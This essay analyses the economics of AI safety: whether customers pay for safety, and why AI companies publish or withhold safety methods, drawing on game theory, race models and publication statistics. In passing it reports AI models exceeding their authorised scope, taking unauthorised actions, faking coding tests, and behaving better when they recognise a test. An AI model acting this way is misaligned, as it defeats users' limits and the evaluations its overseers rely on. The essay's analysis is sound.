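|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 billion |
| 25% | $1.13 billion |
| 50% | $2.26 billion |
| 100% | $4.52 billion |

The last row is an upper limit that a real delay would not reach, because most customers would keep using the previous model. The 80% figure also makes timing look more important than it is. If Anthropic replaces its main models every few months, nearly all its revenue will come from recent models, even if many customers would happily have waited for them.

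Even the smallest loss in the table is almost half of the $974 million operating profit that The Tech Portal reports for the second quarter. Much of that loss would directly reduce profit, because Anthropic must pay for a lot of computing power whether or not it uses it.

A delay looks more expensive if new releases cause all of the company's growth. Growth of 47% in a quarter is about 13.7% a month (1.137³ ≈ 1.47). If one late release pushes back every later one and keeps revenue a month behind, the company loses about 12% of its revenue (1 − 1/1.137) for as long as it stays behind and keeps growing at that pace. That is about $2 billion a quarter, based on third-quarter revenue.

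Anthropic told investors that it delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage of training, so the company may be able to make up time before release. The precaution slowed development, but it also protected the company's property. In its filing, Anthropic warns that spies might take jobs there under false identities to reach its confidential information, CBS News reports.

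On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Dagens PS, citing the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, gives safety as the reason. Reuters, relaying the Journal's story, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. If OpenAI had known how to fix this, it might have had a new product to sell in October.

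OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the sales that the newer model would have added. But Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the halt, and Mowshowitz judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released version 6.2.

In this case a safety problem determined whether a company had a product to sell, but customers had not necessarily asked for more safety. OpenAI may have feared regulators, lawsuits or another public incident. Releasing the model could also have cost more than holding it back. According to The New Republic, Anthropic warns in its filing that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense".

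A company can use a better safety method to release a more capable model earlier instead of making its current one safer. The company's sales would rise, but the public might face as much risk as before.

### The risk that nobody pays for

The most serious objection to relying on customers is that they pay only to prevent failures they would suffer themselves. Suppose a method lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, saving the world an average of $100 million a year. A business that would bear one millionth of the damage gains only $100 a year from the method. It may not pay even that, because the AI company will probably make the same decision about using the method whether or not this one customer contributes, so each customer can leave the cost to the others.

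Insurance sometimes makes a company pay for its risks, because insurers charge more to cover a more dangerous business. But CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Investors can't price the very worst case either, because, as Mowshowitz remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

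AI companies do bear some of the harm from AI incidents through damage to their reputations. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives Anthropic a reason to prevent disasters, but its customers aren't paying for that prevention.

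SaferAI, which grades how AI developers manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, in the newsletter itbb. Anthropic's revenue still grew twelvefold in 2025, which gives no sign that buyers left over weaker protection against catastrophe. This is weak evidence, since probably few customers knew the score and Claude also became much more capable.

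Defenders of the commercial motive can reply that the same defect often causes both kinds of failure. An AI agent that does more than its user authorised might break into a supplier's database to finish an order, leaving the customer with an immediate problem and possibly a lawsuit. The same tendency in a far more capable model could cause a disaster. Anthropic warns in its filing that models might go against a user's intentions by gaining access to other companies' systems, and that the consequences could become more severe as models act more independently.

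Suppose the method in the earlier example also prevents everyday faults that cost the business $50,000 a year. The business would then pay several thousand dollars for the method, and everyone would get the protection against catastrophe as a by-product.

Anthropic is also a customer for its own models, which write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that misaligned behaviour inside the company "could undermine that work" or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. A developer in this position would pay to prevent subtle faults that an outside buyer might never notice.

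Customers pay to reduce catastrophic risk only to the extent that it comes from faults they also meet in daily use. A model that helps a customer build a weapon is doing what that customer wants. A model that behaves well in ordinary work but would misbehave given a rare opportunity gives buyers nothing to complain about. Commercial pressure could even hide a problem, if a company trains its model until the complaints stop without knowing whether it has removed the cause or only the symptoms.

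### Safety that buyers cannot see

Customers who want a safer model may still not pay more for it because they can't tell which model is safer. Suppose each customer values safety at $40 a month and it costs the supplier $30 a month per customer to provide. If customers can recognise the safer model, its supplier can charge up to $40 more than a rival and keep up to $10 of that as extra profit. If they can't, both suppliers charge the same price and the safer one earns $30 less per customer. It could then earn more by dropping the safety measures while still advertising its model as safe.

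Buyers can find some faults by using the product, and Anthropic's largest customers can afford to run their own tests. Rare failures are much harder to detect. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks, a business that gives it 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure. The business could easily conclude that the model is as safe as one that never fails.

A buyer who pays for a safer model needs to know how often it fails and why the figure is trustworthy, but not how the company reduced the failures. A company that wants to be paid for safety therefore has a reason to publish its results and keep its methods secret, much as Anthropic did with its reward-hacking fixes for Claude 4.

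*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, argues that companies that release AI systems should have to show that the systems perform as claimed, and keep showing it after release. Companies have a commercial reason to provide some of this proof, since it helps them sell, but they would prefer to choose which results to show.

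Customers can judge safety much better from test results than from a supplier's reputation. Anthropic presents itself as the company that puts safety first, but Dagens PS reports that its Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that AI agents took in a set of British tests.

Test results can also be unreliable, because a model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. In the September draft, Anthropic called this possibility "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the public filing, it also warns that models have become better at hiding their aims and behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If a model behaves well only during tests, the published failure rate is too low, and customers pay for safety they don't receive.

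A company could get a good safety score by training its model on the test itself, and an outside evaluator may have to examine the training data to rule that out. Because the data can reveal part of the company's safety method, the company could share it with the evaluator in confidence and publish only the verdict. Customers would then have to trust the evaluator, who couldn't show them all the evidence.

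## When a rival's gain is a company's loss

A company benefits from keeping a safety method secret only if it values the sales it would lose by helping its rivals more than it values the improvement in their safety. Outsiders can't measure either value, but they can identify the facts that would determine which is greater. Scholars of international relations did much of this analysis around 1990, when they debated why states turn down agreements that would benefit them.

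### Why states refuse profitable agreements

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist view of world politics. Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them, and conclude that each state must watch how strong the others become. Grieco put a state's view of an agreement into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

In the formula U = V − k × (W − V), V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. The state refuses if U is negative. Suppose an agreement is worth 50 to the state and 150 to its partner, and k is 0.6. Then U = 50 − 0.6 × (150 − 50) = −10, so the state refuses an agreement that would leave it 50 better off. With these gains, it would refuse at any k above 0.5. A company that thought this way would turn down a profitable exchange of safety methods because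 its rival would profit more.

In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) found the formula milder than Grieco's own description of realism, in which a state refuses any deal that would give its partner more. In Lieshout's example, the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, so U is 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5. Because U is positive, the state accepts the deal.

He also objected that Grieco ignored what happens to a state that refuses to cooperate. A state that faces certain destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The same objection applies to companies. If rivals are about to discover a method anyway, a company that refuses to share it keeps its advantage for only a few months.

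Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about the gap hinders cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters much less when there are more states. A state that makes an agreement with one partner may fall behind that partner while moving ahead of everyone left out. In a simplified version of the example, let W be the average gain of all the state's rivals. If the state gains 50, one rival gains 150 and another is left out, W is 75 and U is 50 − 0.6 × 25 = 35. If three rivals are left out instead of one, W falls to 37.5 and U rises to 57.5.

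This works for a private exchange but not for open publication, because every rival can use a published method. If four rivals each gain 150 from it, the average is 150 again and U returns to −10. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, an outline of a European research project, makes a similar objection to Snidal's result for cases where many actors share a public good, though it relies on its author's own master's dissertation. Snidal also allowed that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. The market for the most capable AI models, with three close rivals at the top, looks more like that case than like one with many competitors.

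Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why a state would care that its partner gains more than it does. Earlier writers had treated this concern as a preference that some states had and others didn't. Powell attributed it to the constraints states face. A gap in gains is dangerous only if the partner can later use its extra strength against the state. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's account of the debate, compares this with economics. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, and they attribute changes in its behaviour to changes in the market rather than in its preferences.

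The dispute continued in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco replied that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that this concern weakens as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco objected to.

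Powell's approach suits companies better because it makes k measurable in principle. A rival that profits from an exchange can spend the money on researchers and computing power, build a better model and take customers later. Suppose each dollar the rival gains eventually costs the company c dollars in this way. If the company gains 50 and the rival gains 150, the company's net gain is 50 − 150c, so it should refuse the exchange only if c is more than a third.

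### The same decision in terms of profit

A company that cares only about profit can therefore leave k out altogether. It should publish a safety method if

R + Δp × D > S

S is the profit the company would lose to rivals who adopt the method. R is what publishing brings in through a better reputation and easier hiring. Δp is the fall in the chance of a serious accident at a rival, and D is what such an accident would cost the company.

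The following figures are only an illustration. Let S be $200 million, R $50 million and D $10 billion.

| Fall in the chance of a rival's accident | Gain from publishing | Profit lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $100 million | $200 million | Withhold |
| 1 percentage point | $150 million | $200 million | Withhold |
| 1.5 percentage points | $200 million | $200 million | Indifferent |
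| 2 percentage points | $250 million | $200 million | Publish |

Small errors in the estimate can reverse the decision. Few people would claim to know whether a training method lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point or two. D is even less certain. At $1 billion, the company should publish only if the chance falls by more than 15 points, but at $100 billion, a fall of more than 0.15 points is enough. A company could easily find respectable figures to justify either publishing its methods or keeping them secret.

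The formula does help separate kinds of method. A fix for faked coding tests might have the S of $200 million in the table but lower the chance of a serious accident by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10 million, so the company would keep the fix secret. Publishing a classifier that stops people from getting help with weapons might cost the company $10 million in lost sales and lower the chance by a full percentage point, so the company would publish it unless the details helped attackers.

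D can also be negative, because some of a rival's customers may move to the company after the rival has an accident. If a scandal at the rival brings new regulations that cost the company $2 billion but also sends it customers worth $3 billion, the company gains $1 billion overall and has no commercial reason to prevent the scandal. The argument for sharing depends on accidents making customers and legislators wary of the whole industry. The security incidents of mid-2026 apparently didn't drive away Anthropic's customers, since its revenue kept growing, but an accident that killed people might.

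Rivals may also ignore a published method. If a is the chance that a rival uses it, the company loses S and gains Δp × D only in that case, but gets R either way. It should publish if

R + a(Δp × D − S) > 0

When the method would lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point, the company's expected gain from publishing is $50 million − a × $100 million, where a is the probability that the rival uses the method. The company should publish if it thinks that probability is below 50%. So where lost sales outweigh the benefit of a safer rival, a profit-seeking company has most reason to publish the methods it expects rivals to ignore, because it gains the reputation without losing customers. Counting its safety papers would then overstate how much it helps its competitors.

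A short lead has a similar effect. Suppose the $200 million and the one-point fall both cover a year in which only this company would have the method if it didn't publish. If rivals would find the method themselves after six months, both figures halve, and the two sides are equal at $100 million. If they would find it sooner, the company should publish and get the credit for being first. AI agents that rediscover safety methods cheaply would make short leads more common.

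### Several rivals

Publishing a method gives it to every rival at once, which raises both sides of the comparison, though probably not by the same amount. Suppose each of four rivals has a 3% chance of a serious accident, and the method would lower this to 2%. If their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one falls by 3.7 percentage points, from 11.5% to 7.8%. With D still at $10 billion, that reduction is worth about $370 million to the company, compared with $100 million when there was one rival.

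Lost sales need not grow as fast as these gains when there are more rivals, because a customer can leave only once. If $200 million of the company's profit depends on being the safest supplier, the first rival to catch up may take most of it, leaving the next three to divide the remainder. On these figures, the company would publish its safety methods if it had four rivals but not if it had one. But if each rival sells to a different group of customers, the company could lose $200 million to each, or $800 million in total, which is far more than the $420 million it would gain from safety and reputation.

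A company that shares a safety method privately can choose who receives it. It benefits most from helping a careless developer that sells to different customers, because that developer is likely to have an accident without help and unlikely to take business. It benefits least from helping a careful developer that competes for the same customers. But to help only the careless developer, the company would have to trust it to keep the method secret.

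### When each company waits for the other

A company that would lose by publishing alone may still profit from an exchange. Suppose two companies each have a method like the one in the table, worth one percentage point, and that when one publishes, the $200 million in profit it loses goes to the other. If both share, these losses cancel out, and each keeps $50 million from reputation and $100 million from the other's greater safety. The amounts below are one company's profit in millions of dollars, excluding its savings from having fewer accidents itself, which depend only on the rival's choice.

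| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | 150 | −50 |
| Company withholds | 200 | 0 |

Both companies would rather share their methods and get 150 than withhold them and get nothing, but each does better by withholding, whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the methods lowered the chance of an accident by two percentage points, a company that shared would get 250 if its rival also shared and 50 if it didn't, so both would share without any agreement.

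Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used a table of this kind to study whether companies would invest enough in making AI safe. Their subject was investment in safety, but the reasoning also fits the exchange of methods. Let a, b, c and d stand for the company's profit when both cooperate, when it cooperates alone, when only the rival cooperates, and when neither does. If the company thinks the rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

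p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

They took five conditions for cooperation from this inequality. The examples about sharing in the last column are additions.

| Condition | Meaning | What could bring it about in an exchange of methods |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is high | A record of sharing in the past |
| Shared upside | a is high | Methods that work better together |
| Low exposure | b is not very negative | Sharing a little at a time |
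| Low advantage | c is low | Cutting off a partner that only takes |
| Shared downside | d is low | An accident at one company brings regulation for all |

With the figures above, the company gains $50 million by withholding even if it is certain that the rival will share, so no amount of trust justifies sharing. Now suppose the rival cuts off anyone who takes without giving, so that a company that withholds gets only $60 million, instead of $200 million, before it is cut off. The company should then share if it thinks the rival is at least 36% likely to share.

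Askell and colleagues point out that trust and incentives strengthen each other. A company that shows it has a reason to cooperate gives its rival more reason to do the same, and suspicion spreads in the same way. They list an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the misconceptions companies should correct. They expect cooperation to be harder between close front-runners, because each gains more by letting the other down, and between companies that disagree about how dangerous their systems are, because a cautious company has to worry that a less cautious competitor will take its help and race ahead.

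They admit that their two choices are too simple, since companies can invest more or less in safety and may not know whether a partner has kept its promise. That uncertainty is a serious problem for sharing methods, because a company can describe a method in general terms, publish impressive results and leave out the detail that makes it work. Its rival may spend months finding out whether it received a bad description or made a mistake.

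Repeated exchanges make cooperation easier. Suppose both companies share in every round until one withholds, and never share again after that. A company that withholds gets 200 once and then nothing, while one that keeps sharing gets 150 in every round. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if the company values each round at least a quarter as highly as the one before it. If the rival takes four rounds to notice the withholding, the company must value each round at least 71% as highly. Repetition still doesn't guarantee that sharing will start, because if both companies expect secrecy, neither gains by sharing alone.

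Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development, prompted a similar analysis of speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to full. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below full speed, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge. The threat of a later race can persuade both companies to hold back now, without any government involvement. Yet racing remains a possible outcome even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the companies can. Sharing safety methods would presumably speed up that advance, but if the model is right, sharing alone wouldn't be enough to stop a race.

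### When only the winner gets paid

All of this assumes that a company can come second and still make money. If the first company to reach some level of ability earns nearly all the profit, the companies are competing for a fixed prize, and anything that raises one company's chance of winning lowers another's by the same amount. Grieco's concern about the gap between rivals' gains then applies again, even though the companies still care only about profit.

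Let P be the prize and q the fall in the company's chance of winning it after publication. The company should now publish only if

R + Δp × D > S + q × P

In the illustration, a company whose method lowered the chance of an accident by two percentage points came out $50 million ahead by publishing. If the prize is worth $500 billion, that gain disappears when publishing lowers the company's chance of winning (q) by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. No company could estimate its chance of winning that precisely, so fear of helping a competitor would probably decide whether it publishes.

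The sign of q depends on the method. Publishing a method that lets rivals release new models sooner lowers the company's chance of winning, while publishing one that slows down its users raises that chance if rivals adopt it. A company in a race therefore has a selfish reason to publish methods with a high alignment tax and recommend them strongly, though its rivals would probably recognize this motive.

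The best-known model of a race to advanced AI is *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first published in 2013. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's level of care, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own.

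Suppose there are two teams that know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses care s, the other team can accept defeat, which it values at s(1 − e). Or it can overtake by being less careful than the leader by more than L, which is worth at most s − L. The leader keeps its lead as long as s − L is no greater than s(1 − e), which means that

s ≤ L / e

In the model, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can be careful up to a level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Either raising the enmity to 1 or shrinking the lead to 0.1 alone increases that chance to 80%. Askell and colleagues cite the model's conclusion that a front-runner takes more risks when a competitor is close behind, and Felstead quotes its finding that enmity "can increase the danger of an AI-disaster".

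Sharing safety methods can make AI development safer or riskier. A method that reduces how much precautions slow development lets every team be more careful. But if the method also makes models more capable and helps the follower more than the leader, the lead shrinks and the leader has to take more risks. A careful leader could therefore keep such a method secret for safety rather than profit. Outsiders, and perhaps the leader itself, would find it very hard to tell this motive from a commercial one.

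*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a related result for companies competing for commercial leadership. A company that speeds up gets the full benefit of being early and better odds of winning, but considers only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone. All the companies therefore go faster than they would if they agreed on how much of their computing power to devote to research. In the model, the accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 doesn't slow them, because each company can still choose how much computing power to devote to research. The accord's audits could lower the risk only by making companies put more effort into safety. The main analysis keeps safety effort fixed and doesn't cover whether companies share what they learn from it.

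It is uncertain whether the industry is in such a race. Askell and colleagues stress that companies that enter a market late often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. A race may also have no finishing line, with companies competing indefinitely to stay a little ahead. The third quarter of 2026 looked more like this, as more than one company earned large sums and the title of best model changed hands. But companies act on their expectations, so managers who believe that a decisive lead is possible within a few years will treat q × P as real whether or not the prize exists.

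That belief would also make the prospect of future exchanges a weaker reason to share. A company shares a method today partly because it wants its rival's next one. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* points out that the game changes completely once one player can destroy the other. There may then be no later round in which to punish the winner.

### Research that spills over

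The discussion so far covers safety methods that already exist. A company also has to decide how much to spend on finding new ones, and that decision depends on how much of the benefit will reach its rivals.

Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin set out the standard model of this problem in 1988, in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two companies sell the same product, and each can pay for research that lowers its production costs. A fraction β of any improvement also reaches the other company for free. The companies first choose how much research to do and then compete over sales. The model compares the results when each company chooses its research alone with the results when they choose it together to maximise joint profit but still compete over sales.

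A worked case shows the result. Suppose the highest price any customer would pay is $100 above the original cost of making one unit, each extra unit sold lowers the price by $1, and research that lowers a company's unit cost by x dollars costs 2x² dollars. The companies then choose

alone: x = 100(2 − β) / (18 − (2 − β)(1 + β))

together: x = 100(1 + β) / (18 − (1 + β)²)

Each company's costs fall by its own x plus the fraction β of its rival's.

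| Share that spills over (β) | Own research, deciding alone | Total fall in cost | Own research, deciding together | Total fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $5.90 | $5.90 |
| 0.5 | $9.50 | $14.30 | $9.50 | $14.30 |
| 1 | $6.30 | $12.50 | $14.30 | $28.60 |

When all research spills over between two competing companies, they do half as much of it if they decide separately as they would with no spillover. Each also benefits from the other's work, so their production costs end up the same as with no spillover. If they decide together under full spillover, they do more than twice as much research as they would separately, because neither has to worry about paying for its competitor's improvement. With no spillover, companies that decide together do less research than they would separately, since much of what each company gains comes at the other's expense.

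In the model, when more than half the benefit of one company's research spills over to the other, the research raises the other's profit, so two companies deciding together will do more of it than they would separately. When less than half spills over, research mainly takes business from the other company. Something similar may hold for safety methods that make a product better. But the model leaves out accidents, and its companies can't choose how much spills over, which is the choice at issue for AI companies.

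In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn examined what happens when firms tell each other what they have learned about preventing attacks. Shared information lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money, so each firm spends less. Security improves only if the information more than makes up for the lower spending. Without further incentives, firms also try to benefit from the others' spending while withholding their own information, which leads to too little security. This analysis fits AI well because a company that receives a rival's safety methods may cut its own safety team.

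In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose added competition for customers to the analysis and reached a more hopeful result. In their model, a firm that shares more security information has more reason to invest in security, and vice versa. They also found that sharing is worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes, even though close competitors might seem to have the most to lose. One possible reason is that firms with equally secure products have less need to cut prices to win worried customers.

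The two papers reach different conclusions about whether sharing lowers spending, and either could apply to AI companies. If a borrowed method replaces a company's own work, as a finished classifier might, the company will probably spend less. If the company needs skilled staff to adapt the method, it may have to spend more to benefit at all. Inoculation prompting seems closer to the second case, because a small change in wording can ruin it.

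### Sharing readily and investing too little

A company could be willing to give away its safety methods and still develop far too few of them, so secrecy may not be the main commercial problem.

The argument for sharing safety methods is that customers react differently to incapable models and unsafe ones. If a model can't do a job, a competitor can easily show that its own can, and the customer switches. But a competitor will have trouble proving that its model would never blackmail someone or sabotage a project, because such failures are too rare to appear in a demonstration. After a failure like that, the customer may trust AI less in general instead of switching. A company therefore wins few sales by being safer than its rivals but is badly hurt by a rival's accident, so it should share its safety methods with them.

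The argument doesn't hold for everyday faults such as needless refusals or faked tests, which customers can easily compare. It applies better to rare and serious failures, which matter most to the public.

For those failures, a company may have little to lose by sharing but also little reason to pay for the research. Suppose a major accident would cost five companies $10 billion each and the rest of society $450 billion. A new method would cost $300 million to develop and would lower the chance of that accident by one percentage point if all five used it. Customers wouldn't notice the method, so S is zero.

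A company that already had the method would publish it, because it would gain $100 million from the lower risk and perhaps $50 million in reputation. But $150 million doesn't cover the cost of developing the method, so no company would develop it for profit. The lower risk is worth $500 million to the five companies together and $5 billion, almost 17 times the development cost, to society as a whole.

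For the same reason, Askell and colleagues expected companies to invest too little, since much of the harm from AI would fall on people who are neither its makers nor its customers. They added that a company can't lose more than it owns, so it may treat a disaster that would cost many times its value much like a smaller one that would bankrupt it. They deliberately assumed that companies care only about profit, though they thought this unrealistic. Founders and staff who want to prevent a disaster may pay for research that no customer or shareholder would. That could explain why Anthropic and others do this work at all, but the amount they do would then depend on how long such people stay in charge.

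Requiring companies to publish everything could worsen the shortage of research into safety methods that win customers. A company has less reason to look for such a method if it can't keep it to itself. In the spillover model, research halved when everything reached the rival. This concern doesn't apply to methods customers can't see, because keeping them secret wouldn't earn the company anything.

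Sharing the cost of the research would help in both cases. If the five companies split the $300 million, each would pay $60 million and gain $100 million from the lower risk. Each would still be tempted to let the other four pay, because those four could pay $75 million each and still come out ahead, while the fifth would gain $100 million without paying anything.

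## What AI companies publish, what they withhold, and why

Outsiders can't see how a company estimates lost sales or the value of a safer rival, but they can see some of what it does. If the argument for secrecy is right, companies can keep valuable methods secret, and they gain too little from publishing to make up for the sales they lose. But the leading companies have published hundreds of safety papers, although some of their own staff say the companies keep other work internal.

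### What the companies said they would do

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It did not give competition as a reason. It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important, and committed to "driving the broad adoption" of safety research across the field. OpenAI did not say how soon or in how much detail it would share safety methods.

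Eight years later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out how OpenAI now sees its mission. Altman expected periods when the company would have to work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious alignment problems before going further. He also promised to explain any change in the company's principles. He did not commit to publishing safety research, and a company can work with a few other developers without telling the public anything.

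Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three types. Capabilities research makes models generally better at tasks, and Anthropic mostly doesn't publish this work, to avoid speeding up the field. Research on "alignment capabilities" looks for methods of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work. Anthropic said it had focused on steadily releasing safety research useful to others.

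The policy is hard to apply to methods that make a product both safer and better. Anthropic says its alignment techniques are often "economically valuable" and counts RLHF as safety research. A training change that stops a coding model from faking its tests could fit under either of the first two headings, and Anthropic decides which. Its reason for withholding capabilities research is also hard to check, because a company that cared only about sales would withhold the same papers.

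Google DeepMind made its name with published breakthroughs such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold. In January 2026 its chief executive at the time, Demis Hassabis, said that commercial pressure had changed this, "so some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He called it a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). His remark is good evidence that a commercial motive for withholding research exists, but he was talking about AI research in general, so it doesn't show how much that motive affects safety research.

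### What publishing earns

Researchers build their careers on papers, so a company that lets them publish should find it easier to hire. "If you're not allowed to publish, that's a career killer for a researcher," one person told the Financial Times about DeepMind, as quoted in ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

DeepMind's later recruitment trouble gives this some support. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with tighter publication rules, which the firm's researchers think may have made DeepMind less attractive.

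But a lot else changed in those three years. Current and former staff told Nolan about rivals' pay offers, poor morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. OpenAI's record also suggests that publication isn't decisive in hiring and keeping staff. It publishes far fewer papers than DeepMind, yet in 2025 it hired 5.7 people for every one who left, while Anthropic hired 22.

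Strict rules partly defeat their own purpose if they drive researchers away. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least three in five took what they knew to a direct competitor. People at leading companies told Albergotti that staff move between companies so quickly that the companies might as well publish. Hassabis disagrees and thinks secrecy has slowed the field. Both views may be partly right, since departing employees do spread knowledge, but to fewer companies than a paper would reach.

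Publishing can also make a company more credible to regulators, who have little reason to trust its private assurances, but a company can earn much of this credibility while keeping its methods secret. Regulators mostly need independently checked results, and a tester can often check them without learning how the company trained its model. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It also says that Anthropic shares "some" of its findings on emerging risks on a public blog.

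A company that publishes a test may also influence the standards that everyone later has to meet, and it will already have the staff and tools to meet them. Anthropic has given away data from red teaming, in which people attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. It says in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that this data is costly to produce and that outsiders have downloaded one dataset hundreds of thousands of times. Anthropic also supported including red teaming in the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

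Anthropic said it gave the data away to encourage a "race to the top", in which one company's safety work pushes the others to match it. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that this can happen. If customers don't trust either of two companies' models and one company finds a fix, the other has to find one quickly. But pressure to improve doesn't ensure that every developer becomes safe enough. Anthropic often cites its safety framework, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, as an example of the race working. Meta published its own framework 17 months after Anthropic's.

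A company that announces a large fall in cheating by its models puts pressure on its competitors whether or not it publishes its method. Withholding the method may even increase the pressure, because competitors can lose customers while they look for a solution. Publishing it would help competitors achieve the same reduction sooner, which is better for the public but not obviously better for the company.

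Outside checking is the benefit of publishing that depends most on the details. Other researchers needed to know exactly how to do inoculation prompting to find that it could damage a model's performance. A company can usually get the other benefits by publishing only its results, so the premise that companies gain too little from publishing looks more plausible for detailed methods than for results.

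### Counting the papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues measured how much companies publish. They collected research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for safety-related words, then had an OpenAI model check whether each match was a safety paper. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability out of 9,439, with 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

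The researchers then divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, safety made up about 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The companies' totals for all generative AI research varied widely.

| Company | Citations per paper | Papers | Share of the five companies' papers |
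|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 4% |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 4% |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 4% |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 63% |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 24% |

Google DeepMind's figures include the rest of Google. Meta's are probably too low, because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. A few papers from these companies therefore greatly influence what everyone else studies.

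The number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and that its move from pure research to building Gemini, Google's main AI model, probably contributed too. But the number also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbot business to protect, so some of the decline must have another cause, perhaps a delay in adding new papers to the database.

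The decline also covers all generative AI research. The companies published more papers on alignment and on testing over the same years, so these figures are no evidence that companies were withdrawing from safety publishing as competition grew.

Commercial secrecy alone doesn't explain the topics of the papers either. Customers care a lot about invented facts and coding errors, so a company protecting its sales should be most secretive about how to prevent them. Yet the companies produced 24 of the 52 papers on accuracy (46%), compared with 30% of all the papers. They produced 8 of the 61 papers on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. The numbers are small, and companies may have done far more work on accuracy than they published. Still, customer demand seems to affect what companies study at least as much as it affects what they hide.

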